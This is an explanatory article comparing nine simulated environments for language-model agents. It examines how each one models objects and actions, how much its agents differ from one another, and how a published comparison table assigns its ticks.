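# Comparing simulated environments for language-model agents: objects, agent differences, needs, task scoring and realism

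## What are these environments, and how have they been compared?

A simulated environment for language-model agents is a program that keeps track of a small artificial world, such as a kitchen, an office or a Minecraft landscape, and lets agents act in it. An agent here is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose what to do next. Researchers build such worlds because trials in them are cheap and harmless. If a simulated household robot misjudges a shelf and breaks plates, only some computing time is lost, and the experimenter can reset the kitchen and try again with another model.

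Nine environments that appeared between 2018 and 2025 show how much simulated environments vary: ALFWorld, VirtualHome, C-WAH, TDW-MAT, MineLand, AdaSociety, Smallville, Humanoid Agents and IndoorWorld. In one, a single agent looks for a cloth in a bathroom, while in another, twenty-five agents spread the news of a Valentine's Day party. Anyone choosing an environment for an experiment will eventually come across a paper with a comparison table, which marks the features each environment has, and reading the table correctly takes some knowledge of how the environments work.

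### Observation, action, state change

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) includes a walkthrough that shows the basic mechanism. The task is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub basin. The opening text lists seventeen places in a bathroom, including six drawers, two sinks and a countertop, but doesn't mention a cloth. The agent opens drawer 5 and finds a candle. It closes the drawer and goes to the countertop, where it finds two cloths, a soap bottle and another candle. It takes one cloth, cleans it at a sink, then goes to the bathtub basin and puts the cloth there, which wins the game.

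At every step in this story, the agent receives an observation (here a sentence or two of text) and issues an action (a command such as "open drawer 5"). The environment then updates its world state and returns the next observation. The world state consists of the values, at one moment, of all the variables that describe agents, objects and places. ALFWorld stores it as a list of facts. In an example from the same paper, the player is at a closed microwave with a mug inside. Opening the microwave replaces the fact "closed" with "open" and changes no other facts. A command that changes nothing, such as "sit down", gets the reply "Nothing happens".

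Hartmann and Koller (2024), in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, formalize this with a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*, called the action space. A transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action, and an observation function Ω: *S* × *A* → *O* gives what the agent then perceives. A task adds an initial state *S*₀ and a goal specification *G*. The admissible actions *A*(*s*) are those that lead to a state transition in the current state *s*. For example, "take cloth 1" is admissible at the countertop but not at the toilet. Some set-ups list the admissible actions for the agent at each step and others hide them, which considerably affects how hard the same task is. The world is fully observable when the observation contains the whole state. The bathroom is only partially observable, since the agent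 has to open drawers to learn what is in them.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To play the bathroom game, it needs code that puts the goal, the latest observation and some history into a prompt, extracts a command from the model's answer and passes the command to the environment. This code, together with the prompts, the memory and any planning routines, is called the scaffold.

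The scaffold can handle much of what an agent does. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with five modules, only two of which call the language model. A perception module uses an image-recognition network to find objects in camera pictures. A memory module keeps a map, the progress of the task and a record of past actions and messages. The communication module has the language model draft a message to the partner. The planning module lists the high-level plans currently available, and the language model picks one. An execution module of ordinary code then converts the chosen plan, such as fetching a plate, into single movements. Zhang and colleagues divided the work this way because they found language models effective at high-level planning but poor at low-level control.

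Some agents in these worlds don't contain a large language model in today's sense. The original ALFWorld agent, BUTLER, was a much smaller network that Shridhar and colleagues trained to imitate a rule-based expert. Later researchers used language models in existing worlds.

### Two families

*INDOORWORLD* (Wu, Brudy and colleagues, 2025) divides environments into those for solving physical tasks and those for simulating social life. The symbols above give one way to make this division precise. In a physical task, the goal specification picks out a set of goal states, and the agent succeeds if the world ends up in one of them, for example one where a clean cloth is in the bathtub basin. A social simulation has no assigned goal of this kind. The agents get up, work, chat and go to bed, and the researcher judges whether their behaviour resembles that of humans.

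Wu and colleagues argue that each family has a typical weakness. Task environments tend to treat agents as interchangeable, with the same actions and abilities. Social simulations tend to have a thin physical world, so an agent can "eat" when the environment contains no food, or talk about an object that does not exist. Wu and colleagues are introducing an environment meant to avoid both weaknesses, which gives them a reason to emphasize them, but the two kinds of program do differ in what they track.

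The sorting is rough, because Wu and colleagues count MineLand and AdaSociety among the task environments although both were designed around social behaviour.

### The nine environments

**ALFWorld** came out in 2020 from the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. It has one agent and two matching versions of each household, one in a text game and one in the 3D simulator from an earlier benchmark called ALFRED. The 3D version includes 120 rooms. There are 3,553 training tasks of six types, such as heating something and putting it somewhere.

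**VirtualHome** (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) is the oldest of the nine. Puig and colleagues asked crowd workers to write household activities as small programs, such as "walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit, watch". The team then animated the twelve most frequent actions in six furnished 3D homes with an average of 357 objects each. In the 2018 version, the programs controlled the characters, and the team left learning inside the simulator to future work. A later version, VirtualHome-Social, supports several agents.

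**C-WAH** (Communicative Watch-And-Help) runs on VirtualHome-Social. Zhang and colleagues extended the Watch-And-Help challenge so that two agents can send each other messages while they do household chores. Agents can receive either symbolic descriptions or images. The test set has only ten episodes, each with at most 250 steps.

**TDW-MAT**, or ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport, comes from the same paper and also has two agents. They carry food or other household items through a 3D house to a goal position, and can use containers to help. Each agent sees colour-and-depth images from its own point of view, and sending messages takes time, as talking does in real life. The test set has 24 episodes of 3,000 frames each.

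**MineLand** (Yu, Fu and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University, 2024) puts agents into Minecraft, a 3D game whose world is made of blocks. It reduces each game client to a single thread, so an ordinary desktop computer can run 64 or more agents at once. The agents see and hear only what is nearby and unobstructed, and they have physical needs such as oxygen and food. MineLand includes more than 6,000 tasks.

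Huang, Wang and colleagues, a group around the Beijing institute BIGAI and Peking University, presented **AdaSociety** in a paper of the same name at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Agents gather resources and craft new ones. The state and action spaces expand as they play, and social connections among the agents affect their rewards and the information they get. Researchers can configure the world freely. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) sets up this world with an eight-by-eight grid and four types of agent, each of which can produce one basic resource but can't store it.

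**Smallville** is the simulated town in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues at Stanford and Google, 2023), where twenty-five agents lived for two days of game time. It is a 2D world of small cartoon figures in the style of the computer game *The Sims*, and ChatGPT runs the characters. Much of the paper's contribution is the scaffold: a memory that records experiences in plain language, a step that condenses them into broader conclusions, and a planner. The researchers gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and the agents passed on invitations and turned up.

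**Humanoid Agents** (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023), from the University of Washington, NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, builds on that scaffold by adding emotions, basic needs such as hunger and energy, and a measure of how close two agents' relationship is. It comes with three demonstration settings and a game-like display that runs in a web browser. Most of what is new is in the agents, so "environment" is a slightly loose term for it.

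**IndoorWorld**, the newest, comes from the Université de Montréal, the Mila institute and the research arm of the design-software company Autodesk. It is a text-based office with 25 predefined object types and four job roles. In the main benchmark, six agents (four janitors, an IT administrator and a receptionist) prepare a company event. In separate sessions, the agents have no assigned task and look after their own needs, so IndoorWorld belongs to both families by design.

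### The IndoorWorld comparison table

The most convenient overview of all nine is the table in which Wu and colleagues compare IndoorWorld with the other eight. This is the version in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, with the abbreviations written out:

| Environment | Multi-agent | Agent type | Object interaction | Task evaluation | Life simulation | Fine-grained heterogeneity | Human needs | Real-world fit |
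|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | ✗ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| VirtualHome | ✓ | Homogeneous | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| TDW-MAT | ✓ | Homogeneous | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| C-WAH | ✓ | Homogeneous | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| MineLand | ✓ | Homogeneous | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AdaSociety | ✓ | Homogeneous | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Smallville | ✓ | Heterogeneous | Limited | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
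| Humanoid Agents | ✓ | Heterogeneous | Limited | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| IndoorWorld | ✓ | Heterogeneous | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A reader can guess what most of the columns mean. Object interaction is presumably how much agents can change objects and how much those changes limit what can happen next. Heterogeneity means differences among agents in profile, available actions, ability or knowledge. Task evaluation would be a defined rule for scoring how well an agent did an assigned task, and life simulation would be agents living through a day or longer without an assigned task. Human needs are variables such as hunger or energy that change over time and that actions can restore. Real-world fit is the vaguest, because it could refer to whether the setting exists in reality (an office rather than a world of blocks), how lifelike the behaviour is, or whether scores carry over to real situations.

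Wu and colleagues state no general rule for awarding a tick, and the caption only expands the abbreviations. They do explain a few of the marks in the text. MineLand and AdaSociety count as homogeneous because all their agents share one action space, even though their inventories differ. Smallville and Humanoid Agents get "limited" for object interaction because their physical worlds are too simple.

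The paper gives more detail on fine-grained heterogeneity, which it divides into four levels (profile, actions, capability and knowledge). An appendix table lists Smallville as having two of them, profile and knowledge, but the main table still marks it with a cross. The criterion must therefore require more than two levels, though it is unclear how many. The same appendix shows no differences in actions among Smallville's agents, so they would also count as homogeneous under the test applied to MineLand.

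Some comparisons include written definitions. Hartmann and Koller explain each property before they fill in their survey table, and they give the formula for full observability. *Heterogeneity in Human-LLM Multiagent Systems* (Marcu, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, covers C-WAH, TDW-MAT and VirtualHome-Social. It defines every dimension in one line and cites its source.

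The tables probably differ because a survey is meant to help someone choose among existing environments, while the IndoorWorld table is meant to show why a new one was worth building. IndoorWorld's row, the last in the table, is the only one without a cross, a dash or a "limited". This is common practice and not underhand. Marcu observes that papers introducing a benchmark often compare it with a small set of predecessors on dimensions that their authors consider important. Yu and colleagues did the same a year earlier, in a short table where MineLand, their own environment, comes out ahead. Its columns cover the maximum number of agents, whether humans can join in, whether plans run directly as actions, sociological experiments and the number of tasks. Smallville appears in both tables, but they give quite different impressions of what it lacks. The ticks are best taken as claims to check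 against the papers that describe each environment.

### Features and scores

Even a table with perfect definitions would compare only features of the environments, such as whether agents can get hungry. Readers can check these features in the documentation or code without running an agent. A score, however, is the result of a run, and it depends on the environment, task, scoring rule, language model and scaffold.

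IndoorWorld's results show how much the scaffold matters. Wu and colleagues measured the percentage of objects in the event-preparation task that ended up in the desired state. With the full scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 79.3% and Llama 3.3, an open model, reached 55.2%. The researchers then ran ablations, removing parts of GPT-4o's scaffold to see what they contributed. The average fell to 74.7% without the module that keeps agents on their current task, and to 43.7% when they also removed the map and the record of task progress. The 43.7% is uncertain because it comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 29 points, but it is lower than Llama 3.3's score with the full scaffold, so comparing only those two scores would wrongly rank Llama 3.3 above GPT-4o.

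How the environment is presented to the agent also matters. In ALFWorld, BUTLER completed 40% of a mixed set of tasks in the text version and 19% in the 3D version, both in rooms of a kind it had seen in training. The feature table puts both versions in a single row with the same ticks.

Scores can also come in different units. Zhang and colleagues report the average number of steps to finish the task in C-WAH (lower is better) and the fraction of sub-goals achieved in TDW-MAT (higher is better), although the two environments have identical rows in the IndoorWorld table.

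## What can an agent do with objects?

The IndoorWorld table gives a full tick for object interaction to every environment except Smallville and Humanoid Agents, but the interactions in the seven ticked environments vary widely. An agent in ALFWorld heats a potato with a single command, while an agent in AdaSociety that starts with nothing has to complete 17 crafting operations to get a totem.

In all of these environments, an object is data plus rules. The data are variables, such as whether a cup is clean and which cupboard it is in. The rules are preconditions, which must hold before an agent can perform an action, and effects, which are the changes the action makes. The environments differ in how much a single action accomplishes, what happens when a precondition doesn't hold, and whether there are firm rules at all.

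### Heating a potato in ALFWorld

ALFWorld writes its list of facts in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation from the 1990s for stating planning problems. Every action is a rule that deletes some facts and adds others. The agent doesn't see the list, but a text generator uses it to fill in sentence templates such as "You pick up the … from the …".

One task that Shridhar and colleagues mention is to put a hot potato on the countertop. Choi, Kim and Woo (2025), in *NeSyPr*, a paper on planning with small language models, print goals of this type in PDDL. Adapted to the potato, the goal is

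∃*o* ∃*r*: potato(*o*) ∧ countertop(*r*) ∧ hot(*o*) ∧ in(*o*, *r*),

which means that some potato is hot and is on some countertop. Suppose the potato starts out in a closed fridge. An agent that knows this needs seven commands:

| Command | What changes in the world state | Physical moves in the 3D version |
|---|---|---|
| go to fridge 1 | the agent's location | a series of steps, turns and camera tilts |
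| open fridge 1 | the fridge goes from closed to open | one |
| take potato 1 from fridge 1 | the potato goes from the fridge to the agent | one |
| go to microwave 1 | the agent's location | a series of steps, turns and camera tilts |
| heat potato 1 with microwave 1 | the potato becomes hot | about eight |
| go to countertop 1 | the agent's location | a series of steps, turns and camera tilts |
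| put potato 1 on countertop 1 | the potato goes from the agent to the countertop | one |

The "heat" command leaves out the most detail. In the 3D version, a robot can only step ahead, turn left or right, look up or down, and pick up, put down, open, close or switch objects on or off. To heat a potato, it must open the microwave, put the potato in, close the door, switch the microwave on and off, open the door, take the potato out and close the door again. The "go to" command stands for a whole route. In the 3D version, a path-finding program works out the shortest one on a ready-made map of the room, and the robot follows it without checking its position on the way. If each walk takes ten moves, the seven commands stand for about forty moves.

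In the text version, facts change only through actions, so a hot potato stays hot however long the agent carries it around the kitchen. Shridhar and colleagues also left out the tasks in the original ALFRED benchmark that involve slicing objects or using portable containers such as bowls.

### Household objects as a graph and as physical bodies

VirtualHome represents a home as a graph. The nodes are characters and objects, and the edges are relations between them, such as a plate being on a table. Each step in the household programs from the previous section consists of a verb and the objects it applies to. Carrying out a step changes a property of a node or an edge between two nodes.

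Choi and colleagues rebuilt VirtualHome as a text game and wrote its actions as PDDL rules, which makes the preconditions easy to inspect, though details may differ from the original 3D simulator. A character can walk only if it is neither sitting nor lying down. Walking to an object puts the character next to that object and everything beside it, and no longer next to anything else. The character can plug in an appliance only if it is next to the appliance and the appliance is unplugged. A character sitting on the sofa must stand up and walk to the CD player across the room before plugging it in. Each hand is a separate variable, and one of the goals is to hold toothpaste in the left hand and a toothbrush in the right.

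C-WAH uses the same kind of household, but the planning module that Zhang and colleagues built removes most of the impossible choices in advance, so agents may run into these restrictions less often than a language model that had to write its own commands.

TDW-MAT runs on ThreeDWorld, a physics simulator. Objects have a shape and a position in continuous space, and the simulator computes how they move. The tasks are simple, since agents only carry objects to a goal position and never have to wash or heat them. TDW-MAT thus has a finer model of space than ALFWorld's text version, but its tasks require fewer kinds of change to objects.

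Comparing ALFWorld's text and 3D versions gives an idea of what physics adds. Shridhar and colleagues found it fairly easy to write a rule-based expert for BUTLER to imitate in the text version. Experts that act directly in the 3D simulator tend to fail because some planned moves are physically impossible and the same move doesn't always have the same result.

### Minecraft and the crafting tree

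An agent in MineLand can either use low-level actions, such as walking, jumping and interacting with a block, or write code that calls Mineflayer, a programming interface for controlling Minecraft characters. One program might collect 20 blocks of dirt or mine five oak logs. Yu and colleagues chose code because a plan in ordinary language would need a second model to translate it into moves, and that model would add its own errors.

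Code of this kind takes a while to run, and the world keeps changing in the meantime. MineLand therefore divides its execution into steps of 50 to 200 milliseconds. Before each step, the agent learns whether its last piece of code is still running, has finished or has hit an error, and then either resumes the code or replaces it. An agent that receives a message from another agent while mining can stop and answer.

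In Minecraft, an agent needs some objects to get others. To get diamonds, the agent that Yu and colleagues built first had to get, in turn, a crafting table, a wooden and a stone pickaxe, iron ore, coal, a furnace, iron ingots and an iron pickaxe. It got diamonds in two out of six attempts. Food also takes several steps. In a short scripted scene, a hungry character kills a pig, gets a porkchop, cooks it and eats it.

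AdaSociety has similar dependencies on a 2D grid, with 15 resources and nine crafting recipes. An agent can pick up and drop resources, and it combines them by standing on a suitable square and choosing "synthesize". It also needs certain tools to see some resources. It must carry a hammer to see coal, a torch to see iron, a shovel to see clay, and a pickaxe to see gem ore. Huang and colleagues don't tell the agents the recipes, so the agents have to discover them.

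The totem, at the top of this tree, takes two gems, a piece of pottery and a unit of steel. Cutting gems requires a cutter, made from two steel and three stone. Mining the gem ore requires a pickaxe, made from three steel and two wood, and digging the clay requires a shovel, made from two steel and two wood. Each unit of steel uses up one iron and one coal, and the agent can't find either without a torch and a hammer. Under the published recipes, a single agent needs 32 units of raw material and 17 crafting operations, eight of them for steel, to make its first totem. Agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) rarely got far. In a mini-game with all the recipes, the best of four methods earned about 17% of what an optimal player would.

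Each agent also has an inventory with a maximum for every resource. In one mini-game, a "carpenter" can hold only one hammer, and a "miner" can't carry wood or stone. The miner can't make a hammer, so it depends on the carpenter dropping one.

### Objects that a language model updates

Smallville stores its town as a tree. The root is the whole world, the branches are places such as houses, a café and the rooms inside them, and the leaves are objects such as a stove or a bookshelf. Each agent keeps its own copy of the parts it has visited, and this copy can go out of date while the agent is elsewhere. When an agent decides to do something, the language model picks a suitable place from the tree, and the agent walks there.

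In Smallville, unlike in the other worlds, a language model rather than a fixed rule determines how an action changes an object. The scaffold describes the action to the model and prompts it for the object's new state. In an example from Park and colleagues, an agent makes espresso for a customer, and the model changes the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". The state is a phrase in plain English, so it can be almost anything. A human user can also rewrite the state. If the user sets a stove to "burning", the agent who lives there notices and turns the stove off.

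This is flexible and takes little work, because nobody has to write rules for making coffee. But an agent can brew coffee in a machine that has no beans unless the language model accounts for the missing beans. Park and colleagues describe errors of this type. Some agents entered a one-person dormitory bathroom while somebody else was inside, and a few went into shops after closing time. A precondition such as "the bathroom is empty" would have prevented the first error. Yu and colleagues make the general point that an agent in Smallville that plans to cook always succeeds. They were presenting a competing simulator, but their description fits how the object states work.

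Smallville's objects are still more than words, since their states persist and other agents can see them. Wu and colleagues complain that agents in social simulations eat without any food in the environment. Those simulations lack a variable for food, while Smallville's espresso machine has a variable but no rules.

Humanoid Agents is harder to place, because most of what it adds to Smallville's approach concerns the agents and not the objects.

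### Weights, cupboards and reserved repairs in IndoorWorld

IndoorWorld returns to firm rules, written as classes in the programming language Python. A class is a template for one type of object, such as a computer, and defines its variables and the actions it offers. A configuration file then specifies the objects in the office. An excerpt printed by Wu and colleagues includes a dirty 0.3-kilogram cup on a kitchen counter and a closed 30-kilogram cabinet that is fixed in place.

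The program builds the list of available actions by going through the objects in the agent's location and collecting the actions each object's class allows. Objects inside a closed container add no actions, so an agent has to open a cabinet before it can take a cup out. An agent can turn a computer on or off, depending on its current state, but only an agent with the repair skill can repair one, which in practice means the IT administrator. An agent also can't move a podium that is too heavy for it, and in one run the IT administrator asked a janitor for help.

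Moving a container can have surprising side effects because its contents move with it. In one run of the event-preparation task, the agents brought a table with clean cutlery to the event area, but one of them then carried the table and cutlery back to the kitchen. The completion rate dropped sharply.

The main drawback of this approach is that someone has to write the preconditions and effects for each new type of object. Wu and colleagues hope to generate object properties automatically from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. IndoorWorld also has no physics, so its text engine doesn't work out whether a plate fits on a crowded table.

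A newer simulator from Tsinghua University has a similar office but somewhat stricter rules for objects. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* to test a system that coordinates robots and office workers. The simulator's portable items have a mass and dimensions (a stapler weighs 220 grams and measures 13 by 4 by 5 centimetres), and each robot has a maximum load. To hand over an object, one agent must offer it and the other must then take it in a separate action.

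### When an action fails

How much an agent can learn from a failed action depends on the environment's reply. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" whether the agent misspelled an object's name, tried to take something that isn't there or did something pointless. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent that always issues its most probable command tends to repeat the same mistake, because the reply doesn't indicate what went wrong. They had the agent generate alternative commands after a failure and try up to five in order until one worked.

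In the sample code for IndoorWorld, replies to failed actions give a reason, such as that a device already works or that the agent can't find it in the current location. The sample is simplified, so the real program may behave differently. Sun and colleagues likewise use standard messages for unmet preconditions. Such replies are much more useful to a language model than "Nothing happens".

An agent in MineLand can fail because its code has a bug or because it meets an obstacle, so it has a component that compares the result with the plan. By default it gets three attempts at code that produces errors and two at a plan that doesn't work, and no piece of code may run for longer than 100 seconds of game time. When GPT-4 controls the agents in AdaSociety, it writes only high-level plans. Handwritten functions break these down into single moves, and a monitoring function prompts GPT-4 for a new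 plan if the current one is impossible.

These differences affect scores. An agent may recover quickly from errors in one environment because the error messages there are helpful, but could get stuck in ALFWorld.

### Counting actions

Wu and colleagues also compare environments by the number of actions they support:

| Environment | Number of actions | Example of one action |
|---|---|---|
| IndoorWorld | 38 | brew coffee |
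| VirtualHome | 18 | plug in a CD player |
| AdaSociety | 12 | turn one wood and one stone into a hammer |
| ALFWorld | 9 | heat a potato, including all handling of the microwave |
| C-WAH | 8 | send a message |
| TDW-MAT | 7 | pick up an item |

The number of actions an environment offers is nearly useless as a measure of object interaction, mainly because a single action in one environment can take a long sequence of actions in another. IndoorWorld presents its 38 actions as a sign of a richer world that allows more realistic tasks and more varied behaviour. This is partly right, since an agent with separate actions for cleaning, repairing and booking a room can do things that an agent in TDW-MAT can't.

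Wu and colleagues count 13 actions for ALFRED and nine for ALFWorld, although the two share the same households. ALFWorld has fewer because some of its actions combine several of ALFRED's. "Heat", for example, replaces a series of opening, closing and switching actions. The count therefore makes ALFRED look only slightly richer than ALFWorld, even though only ALFRED requires the agent to operate the microwave step by step. In AdaSociety, all 17 operations on the way to a totem use the same action, "synthesize", so the crafting tree adds almost nothing to the total.

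The number of actions an environment lists also depends on how its designers name them. IndoorWorld's list includes "heat food", which names the type of object, while ALFWorld has a single "heat" that works on potatoes, mugs and eggs. Splitting "heat" into "heat food" and "heat drink" would turn one action into two without letting agents do anything new. A short list of verbs can also produce a very large number of commands. Shridhar and colleagues found that filling in ALFWorld's command templates with every available object yielded thousands of commands per step in some situations.

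It isn't clear what counts as an action, either. Shridhar and colleagues list 11 commands for ALFWorld, two more than Wu and colleagues. The difference is probably "inventory" and "examine", which give the agent information without changing the world. For VirtualHome, the 2018 paper describes 12 animated actions, so the figure of 18 must come from a later version or a different way of counting. AdaSociety has no fixed number of actions, because each newly crafted resource adds options for picking up and dropping. IndoorWorld's 38 actions are the total for all job roles, and no single agent can perform them all. A janitor, for example, can't repair a computer.

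The count leaves out MineLand, Smallville and Humanoid Agents. MineLand and Smallville have no obvious number of actions, because an action in MineLand can be any program that uses the Mineflayer interface, and an action in Smallville can be any activity the language model describes. Measuring object interaction by the number of actions would put Smallville near the top, even though its objects obey no rules.

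### A scale for object interaction

A better measure would look at how an action changes what agents can do next. In the notation from the previous section, it would compare the admissible actions *A*(*s*) before an action *a* with the admissible actions *A*(*T*(*s*, *a*)) after it. The five levels below are a proposal based on this idea.

1. **Named objects.** Agents talk about an object or claim to use it, but the world state has no variable for it. An agent eats lunch, and no food disappears.
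2. **Changing states.** The object has a variable that actions can change, but no rule connects this variable to later actions. The coffee machine in Smallville goes from "off" to "brewing coffee", and every agent can still do whatever it could do before.
3. **Constraining states.** Changing the object changes what is possible next, so *A*(*T*(*s*, *a*)) differs from *A*(*s*). Opening the fridge makes it possible to take the potato.
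4. **Scarce objects.** There isn't enough for everyone, so one agent's action can remove an action from another agent's admissible set. If somebody eats the last apple, nobody else can.
5. **Continuous physics.** Objects have positions and shapes in continuous space, and whether an action works depends on distance, contact and obstacles.

The fourth level makes planning harder because other agents also change the world. *AIvilization v0* (2026), which describes a large simulated society, separates the variables that belong to one agent from those that all agents share. An action changes both the agent's own variables and the shared ones. Other agents have usually acted by the time an agent makes its next decision, so the shared state is no longer the one it planned for. For example, an agent might plan to fetch bread from the pantry, but another agent might take the bread first.

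The first three levels build on each other, because a state can't constrain anything unless it can change. Scarcity and physics are better thought of as two separate additions to the third level. AdaSociety has scarcity without physics, and TDW-MAT has physics without competition. With this in mind, the environments can go on the scale as follows:

| Environment | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
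| Humanoid Agents | 1 or 2 | builds on Smallville's approach; little sign of rules for objects |
| Smallville | 2 | the language model rewrites object states; agents enter an occupied bathroom |
| ALFWorld, text version | 3 | PDDL rules; only one agent, so no competition |
| ALFWorld, 3D version | 3 and 5 | same tasks in a simulator with physics |
| VirtualHome | 3 | a seated character has to stand up before it can walk |
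| C-WAH | 3 | same household model; the two agents share a goal |
| TDW-MAT | 3 and 5 | carrying and containers in a physics simulator; the two agents share a goal |
| MineLand | 3 and 4 | tools depend on other tools; agents can compete for food and materials |
| AdaSociety | 3 and 4 | crafting tree; limited resources on a shared map |
| IndoorWorld | 3 and 4 | closed cupboards block access; food and clean cups run out |

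A few of these placements are debatable. In C-WAH and TDW-MAT, an agent can take an object that its partner was about to fetch, which meets the formal part of the fourth level. But both agents want the object to end up in the same place, so the partner makes a wasted trip but isn't deprived of anything. MineLand also has some physics, such as agents running out of oxygen under water, though its world consists of blocks and time advances in 50-millisecond ticks.

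Scarcity also depends on the settings. In IndoorWorld's layout experiment, the pantry has only two pieces of bread, two apples and a few clean cups, and in another experiment up to eight thirsty agents share one water dispenser. The cafeteria in the same office never runs out of anything. If a researcher made every pantry unlimited too, the environment would be at the third level.

The scale agrees with the object-interaction column of the IndoorWorld table. All seven environments with a tick reach the third level, and the two marked "limited" don't, so the column appears to record whether objects constrain what agents can do next. It doesn't distinguish further among the environments with a tick. VirtualHome and AdaSociety both have one, but only AdaSociety is suitable for studying how agents compete for materials. Neither the tick nor the action count would help a robotics researcher find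 the two environments where an object can be a few centimetres out of reach.

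## How much do the agents differ from one another?

The rules for an object can be the same for every agent or depend on who is acting. In IndoorWorld, only the IT administrator can repair computers, so other agents have to find the administrator and explain the problem. If every agent could repair computers, the nearest one would do it without having to coordinate with anyone.

### Four levels of difference in an office

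Wu and colleagues let agents differ at four levels:

| Level | What differs | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | persona and role | Ryan is a friendly receptionist, Irene an organized IT administrator |
| Action space | which actions an agent can perform | only IT administrators can repair devices |
| Capability | how well or how fast an agent performs the same action | janitors clean faster, and strong agents can move heavier objects |
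| Knowledge | what an agent knows | at first, only receptionists know the password for booking a room |

In the notation from the first section, let *A*ᵢ(*s*) be the admissible actions of agent *i* in state *s*. Two agents have different action spaces if one can, in some state, do something that the other can't do in any state. They differ in capability if both can perform an action but the transition function gives different results. For example, a dish is clean sooner when a janitor washes it than when another agent does.

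The border between these two levels isn't sharp. In a sample configuration file, Ryan has a strength of 65 kilograms and Irene has 30. Both can move objects, but only Ryan could move a 50-kilogram cupboard. With that cupboard, Irene's lower strength has the same effect as lacking the action.

A profile changes only the text that the language model reads before it chooses an action, not which actions are admissible or what results they have. A researcher can therefore give an agent a profile in any environment, even ALFWorld, without changing the environment's code. Differences in action space and capability are harder to add because the environment has to enforce them.

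Knowledge is also partly text, but in IndoorWorld it affects whether an agent's actions succeed. In one run, an agent named Jeff tried to reserve a meeting room with a password that the language model had made up, and the booking failed. Jeff then asked Ryan for the password and got the room. If the environment had accepted any password, Jeff would not have needed to ask Ryan.

Agents don't always use their differences. Wu and colleagues saw that a receptionist may wash the dishes instead of asking a janitor, who would be much faster. Agents can also differ in what they know simply because they are in different rooms, without anyone configuring it. Irene once kept making tea in the kitchen because she didn't know that her colleagues had already brought enough to the event area.

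### The other environments on the same levels

The IndoorWorld paper applies the four levels to three other systems in an appendix table. One of them, D2A, isn't among the nine environments and simulates daily activities with agents that act on their desires.

| Environment | Profile | Action space | Capability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | not mentioned |
| Humanoid Agents | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | not mentioned |
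| Smallville | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| IndoorWorld | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Humanoid Agents has only one tick here, for profile, but the main comparison table therefore lists it as "heterogeneous". The same table lists MineLand as homogeneous, although its agents can have profiles too. MineLand stores a personality and a persona in each agent's memory and sets personality traits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives first. Both fields contain "None" by default, so they are easy to overlook.

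As with Smallville, the two classifications are inconsistent with each other. The main table's classifications seem to be based on action spaces for the task environments and on profiles for the social simulations.

Among the household environments, ALFWorld has only one agent. Wu and colleagues describe the agents in VirtualHome and TDW-MAT as having identical capabilities, and they class those in C-WAH as homogeneous.

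At the knowledge level, it seems better to separate what agents learn during a run from what the researcher tells some of them at the start, such as the booking password or the plan for the Valentine's Day party in Smallville. The two partners in TDW-MAT each see only their own surroundings, so after a few minutes one may know where the apples are while the other doesn't. If that counted, nearly every world with several agents and limited vision would get a tick.

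### Carpenters and miners in AdaSociety

AdaSociety is the hardest environment to classify. Wu and colleagues count its agents as homogeneous because the agents share an action space, but Huang and colleagues, who built it, call them heterogeneous.

Two parameters make AdaSociety's agents differ. The first is the inventory limit for each resource. The second is a preference *h*ᵢ(*ρ*), which sets how much agent *i* values resource *ρ*. The reward that the agent gets for a resource is

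*R*ᵢ(*ρ*) = *m*ᵢ(*ρ*) · *h*ᵢ(*ρ*) · *r*(*ρ*),

where *m*ᵢ(*ρ*) is the amount in its inventory and *r*(*ρ*) is the resource's basic value, the same for everyone.

Both parameters are built into AdaSociety, but their default values make all agents alike. Capacity is unlimited and every preference is 1. The mini-game with the full crafting tree, called Exploration, keeps these defaults, so its agents differ only in where they start and what happens to them afterwards. The other three mini-games have two kinds of agent, in an easy and a hard version:

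| Version | Carpenter | Miner |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | can hold one hammer | can't hold wood or stone; values hammers at double |
| Hard | can hold one hammer; can't hold coal | can hold one torch; can't hold stone or iron |

In the easy version, wood and stone are worth 1 each, and a hammer is worth 5 to a carpenter and 10 to a miner. Under these limits, a carpenter with five wood and five stone can make only one hammer alone and keep the other eight pieces, for a total of 13. A miner can't make anything alone. If the two cooperate, the carpenter can make five hammers and drop them one by one for the miner to pick up. The hammers are then worth 50, or 25 each if the pair shares equally. Without the limits and the difference in preferences, the carpenter could keep all five hammers, and handing them over would gain nothing.

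By the definition above, carpenters and miners have different action spaces, although they share the same verbs (move, pick up, drop, synthesize and communicate). In the hard version, a carpenter can't pick up coal in any state, so it can't make a torch, which requires coal. The prompt for GPT-4 lists separate plans for a carpenter, which include crafting a hammer but not a torch.

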